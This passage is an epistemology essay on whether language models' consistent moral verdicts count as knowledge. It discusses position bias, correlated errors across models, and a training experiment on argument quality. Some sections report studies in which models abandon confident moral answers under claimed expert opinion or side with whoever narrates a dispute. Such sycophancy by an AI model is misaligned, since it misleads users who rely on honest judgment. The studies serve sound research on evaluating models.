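Knowledge doesn't have to be difficult, so knowing not to run over pedestrians can count as moral knowledge even if a critic finds it trivial. Someone who knows only twenty words of Portuguese knows some Portuguese, and most of what people know about morality is as ordinary as the rule about pedestrians.

A more serious worry is that a model could pass these tests without judging the acts. "I accelerate and hit the pedestrian" sounds bad, so a model could choose correctly just by avoiding harsh words. The same method would lead it to wrongly reject cutting open a patient in surgery that she needs to survive. Its correct answer about the pedestrian would therefore be unsafe, meaning that the method behind it could easily have produced a wrong one. A test of clear cases should therefore include many where the right action sounds harsh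 or the wrong one sounds kind.

Evidence from inside models doesn't settle whether they use such shortcuts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* identified attention heads that help models prefer the better version in each pair. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text. Removing these heads reduced the preference by 30% for moral pairs, 35% for normative pairs and 30% for descriptive pairs, so the heads are not specific to morality. That alone doesn't count against moral knowledge, since people also use general abilities, such as memory and reading, when they judge a moral case.

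The defender must also pick out the clear cases without looking at the model's answers. If "clear" just means that the model never changes its verdict, then the model is consistent in clear cases by definition, and this doesn't show whether its verdicts are right. Agreement among people is a better guide to which cases are clear, though large majorities have been wrong, for example about slavery.

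A model's confidence is a limited guide to its moral knowledge. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine older models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. When this claimed opinion contradicted answers that matched the benchmark and that the model had given with a probability above 0.9, models abandoned 41.2% of the moral answers but only 19.3% of the factual ones.

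However, these moral questions may have been faulty. Without any pressure, the nine models averaged 50.3% on them, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4o scored 48.6%. Since most of the much older models in the MoralChoice survey got clear cases right, a problem with the questions, labels or format is at least as likely as total moral ignorance. The models did reverse their answers, but they may not have done so in clear cases.

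### Which process has to be reliable

The other way to narrow the claim faces an old problem for reliabilism. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near the house. A reliabilist would say her belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. But the particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, and reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable type of process can have it.

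Those events belong to many types at once. Smith is seeing something, classifying a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window. People succeed at these tasks at very different rates. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" until it specifies which type matters. They require a general principle for choosing the type, one that gives plausible results about which beliefs are justified without appealing to how good the believer's evidence is. Choosing the type case by case would be like explaining a horse's victory by saying that it was "the suitable type" of horse. They doubt that any principle will meet these requirements.

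Suppose a model correctly answers that the employee was wrong to read his colleague's private messages. That one answer belongs to at least these types:

- the model's answers to this exact prompt;
- its answers to this case in any ordinary wording, with the options in either order;
- its answers to clear cases;
- its answers to moral questions of every kind.

Defenders and critics can each choose the type whose record best supports their view. Scherrer and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they averaged a model's choices over six question forms, and they noted that different weights for the forms could lead to different conclusions. They weighted the forms equally, though few people who ask a chatbot for advice would use any of them.

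Conee and Feldman borrow a definition from William Alston, on which a process type is reliable if it would yield mostly true beliefs across a wide range of situations of the kind we typically meet. Like the safety condition, this definition lets the defender set aside prompts that only a long search would find, but not the effects of reordering the options.

*Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) proposes that the relevant type of process depends on how the believer forms her degree of confidence. If we treat a model's probability for "wrong" as its confidence, then the order of the options influences that confidence when the model is asked once. A program that asks in both orders and averages the results forms its confidence differently, so it would count as a different process, and this is a principled reason to assess the two separately. But if only the averaging process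 is reliable, the program may know the answer while the model does not when asked once, as most users ask it.

### A bias that averaging removes and an error that it leaves

Whether averaging produces a reliable process depends on why the model goes wrong. Suppose a model's position bias multiplies the odds of whichever verdict comes first by 6. Based on content alone, the model would favour the correct verdict by 3 to 1 in one invented case and the false verdict by 3 to 1 in another. The table gives the probability that a single answer is correct.

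| What the content alone favours | Correct verdict listed first | Correct verdict listed second | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The correct verdict, 3 to 1 | 95% | 33% | 64% |
| The false verdict, 3 to 1 | 67% | 5% | 36% |

Even if the content favours the correct verdict, the model is usually wrong when that verdict comes second. Someone who asks 50 times in each order can expect about 64 correct answers out of 100, and the majority answer will be correct more than 99.9% of the time. Another method needs only two answers, one in each order, and accepts the verdict only if they match. They match only about 35% of the time, but matching answers are correct 90% of the time. This is because the bias towards the first verdict helps each verdict once and cancels out, leaving odds of 3 × 3 to 1, or 9 to 1, in favour of the correct one.

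If the content favours the false verdict, the same procedures still remove the same bias, but they make the result worse. A single answer would have been correct 36% of the time, but the majority answer is almost always false, and matching answers are false 90% of the time.

Suppose a model judges 100 cases and the content favours the correct verdict in 90 of them. The model is right about 61% of the time when asked once with the options in random order, while the majority over many answers is right about 90% of the time. The majority verdicts hardly ever change between runs, so rerunning the procedure won't reveal which ten are false.

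Averaging also removes an influence only if the procedure varies it. Shaw and colleagues averaged their MoralChoice results over both orders of the options, but the irrelevant stories still shifted the models' choices. To cancel that effect, researchers would have to ask the question with and without many kinds of irrelevant text.

### Consulting several models

Different models might make different mistakes, so a majority of models could correct an error that one model always makes. This works only as far as their errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula. If each of N models is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between whether one model is right and whether another is, the share of models that are right has a variance of

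p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows if there is no correlation, but with a positive correlation ρ it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many models someone consults.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged which of two responses was better. By the formula, these ten provide about as much independent information as 3.5 uncorrelated models, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 4.8. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. According to the paper, the figure of 3.5 does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

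Shared errors are easy to see on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

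*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combined several models' moral judgments and found that a single outlier could significantly distort a simple average.

Leading models also share moral leanings that persist when the order of the options is reversed. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) presented ten conflicts between values, such as honesty against equity, to people and to 23 models. It showed each conflict in both orders and compared the choices that stayed the same, so position bias can't explain the results. In three of the ten conflicts, most of the models' choices went against the human majority. Where the two majorities agreed, 87% to 99% of the models' choices matched the shared majority, compared with 52% to 74% of people's. But a human majority of 52% is poor evidence of what is right,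 so we can't tell whether the models share an error or only a preference.

### Training a model to be consistent

If consistency were enough for knowledge, developers could create moral knowledge by training models not to change their verdicts. Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind had a different aim in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded Gemma-4 4B for good arguments, in the hope that a model that argues well would also judge well. Greater consistency was a by-product. The training worked as follows:

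1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program kept the 156 in which someone could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
2. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, and Gemma wrote eight arguments for each pairing.
3. Gemma itself compared every two arguments in both orders and chose the better one. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.
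4. The training made the model more likely to produce arguments like the winners, with a penalty for length.

The reward did not depend on whether the argument's conclusion was true. The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdicts that changed with the option order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
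| Verdicts that changed with the option order, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Moral sycophancy (siding with whoever tells the story) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model's replies sounded more confident. They used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and the share that gave only indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model sided with narrators almost as often as before and accepted users' framing more often. Because the model had scored its own replies for framing, the researchers had a larger model score them again. The larger model flagged far more replies for accepting the users' framing, but the share it flagged showed a similar rise after training, from 54.3% to 58.6%.

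The new consistency also did not extend to comparing arguments written by people. The trained model's preference changed with the order of the two arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The four arbitrary worked examples that made the original model steadier in ambiguous scenarios also increased its reversals in clear scenarios from 1.2% to 4.4%. With similar examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of advice posts. Four carefully chosen examples reduced reversals in ambiguous scenarios to 2.1%, and another such set reduced sycophancy to 26.8%. But with the chosen examples, the model called 32 of 587 clear scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

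The sycophancy test partly measures consistency, although the researchers treat it as a test of whether judgments are valid. A model that sides with whichever party is narrating changes its view of the dispute when the narrator changes. So the sycophancy result mainly shows that a model can become steadier under one change in presentation while staying just as unsteady under another.

The fables come closer to testing whether the model's answers are correct. But finding the moral of a fable mostly requires interpreting a story, and a reader can identify the lesson without believing it. The drop of about three points is therefore weak evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse. The results better support the more modest conclusion that halving the reversals didn't improve it. The researchers trained only one small model, and only once per method, but two variants of the training gave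 the same pattern.

### What could check a consistent verdict

Removing a model's reversals does not necessarily remove its errors. Suppose a model judges 100 cases in both orders, reverses itself in 20, and is right both times in the other 80. One verdict in each reversed pair is false, so its average error rate is 10%. Training could reduce the flip rate to zero by making the model give the true verdict in both orders in all 20 cases, which would also reduce the error rate to zero. It could also do so by making the model give the false verdict in both orders, which would double the error rate to 20%.

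To tell these outcomes apart, a tester needs evidence about which verdicts are true. In mathematics a program can check a proof, but no comparable program exists for morality. The logic program in the Gemma experiment could confirm that two duties conflicted, but it could not determine which duty should give way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, saying that correctness in such judgments is undefined. A defender of moral knowledge can't accept that, because knowledge requires truth.

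A tester can still check the ordinary facts on which many moral verdicts depend, such as whether the colleague had agreed to let the employee read his messages. If a model condemns the employee because it has overlooked that agreement, the tester can find the mistake without settling any dispute in ethics. She can likewise detect when a model accepts a user's false premise, as a model trained to give firm verdicts may do.

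A tester can check the moral part of the verdict by comparing the model's answers in clear cases with those that nearly everyone accepts, preferably using stories that were not in its training data. Since models learn from what people write, their agreement with people is not independent evidence that people are right. But a model can still know what people know, just as a child who learns from her parents that cruelty is wrong can know it without independent proof.

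It is harder to judge how far success on clear cases supports a model's other verdicts. A procedure that gives the accepted answer in 99 out of 100 clear cases is probably reliable on similar cases. But in a dilemma, a small bias or a slight error in weighing two duties can decide the verdict, and clear cases would rarely reveal the flaw. Even if the model gave the same answer every time about the mother who wants help to die, the tester would have no agreed answer to compare it with.
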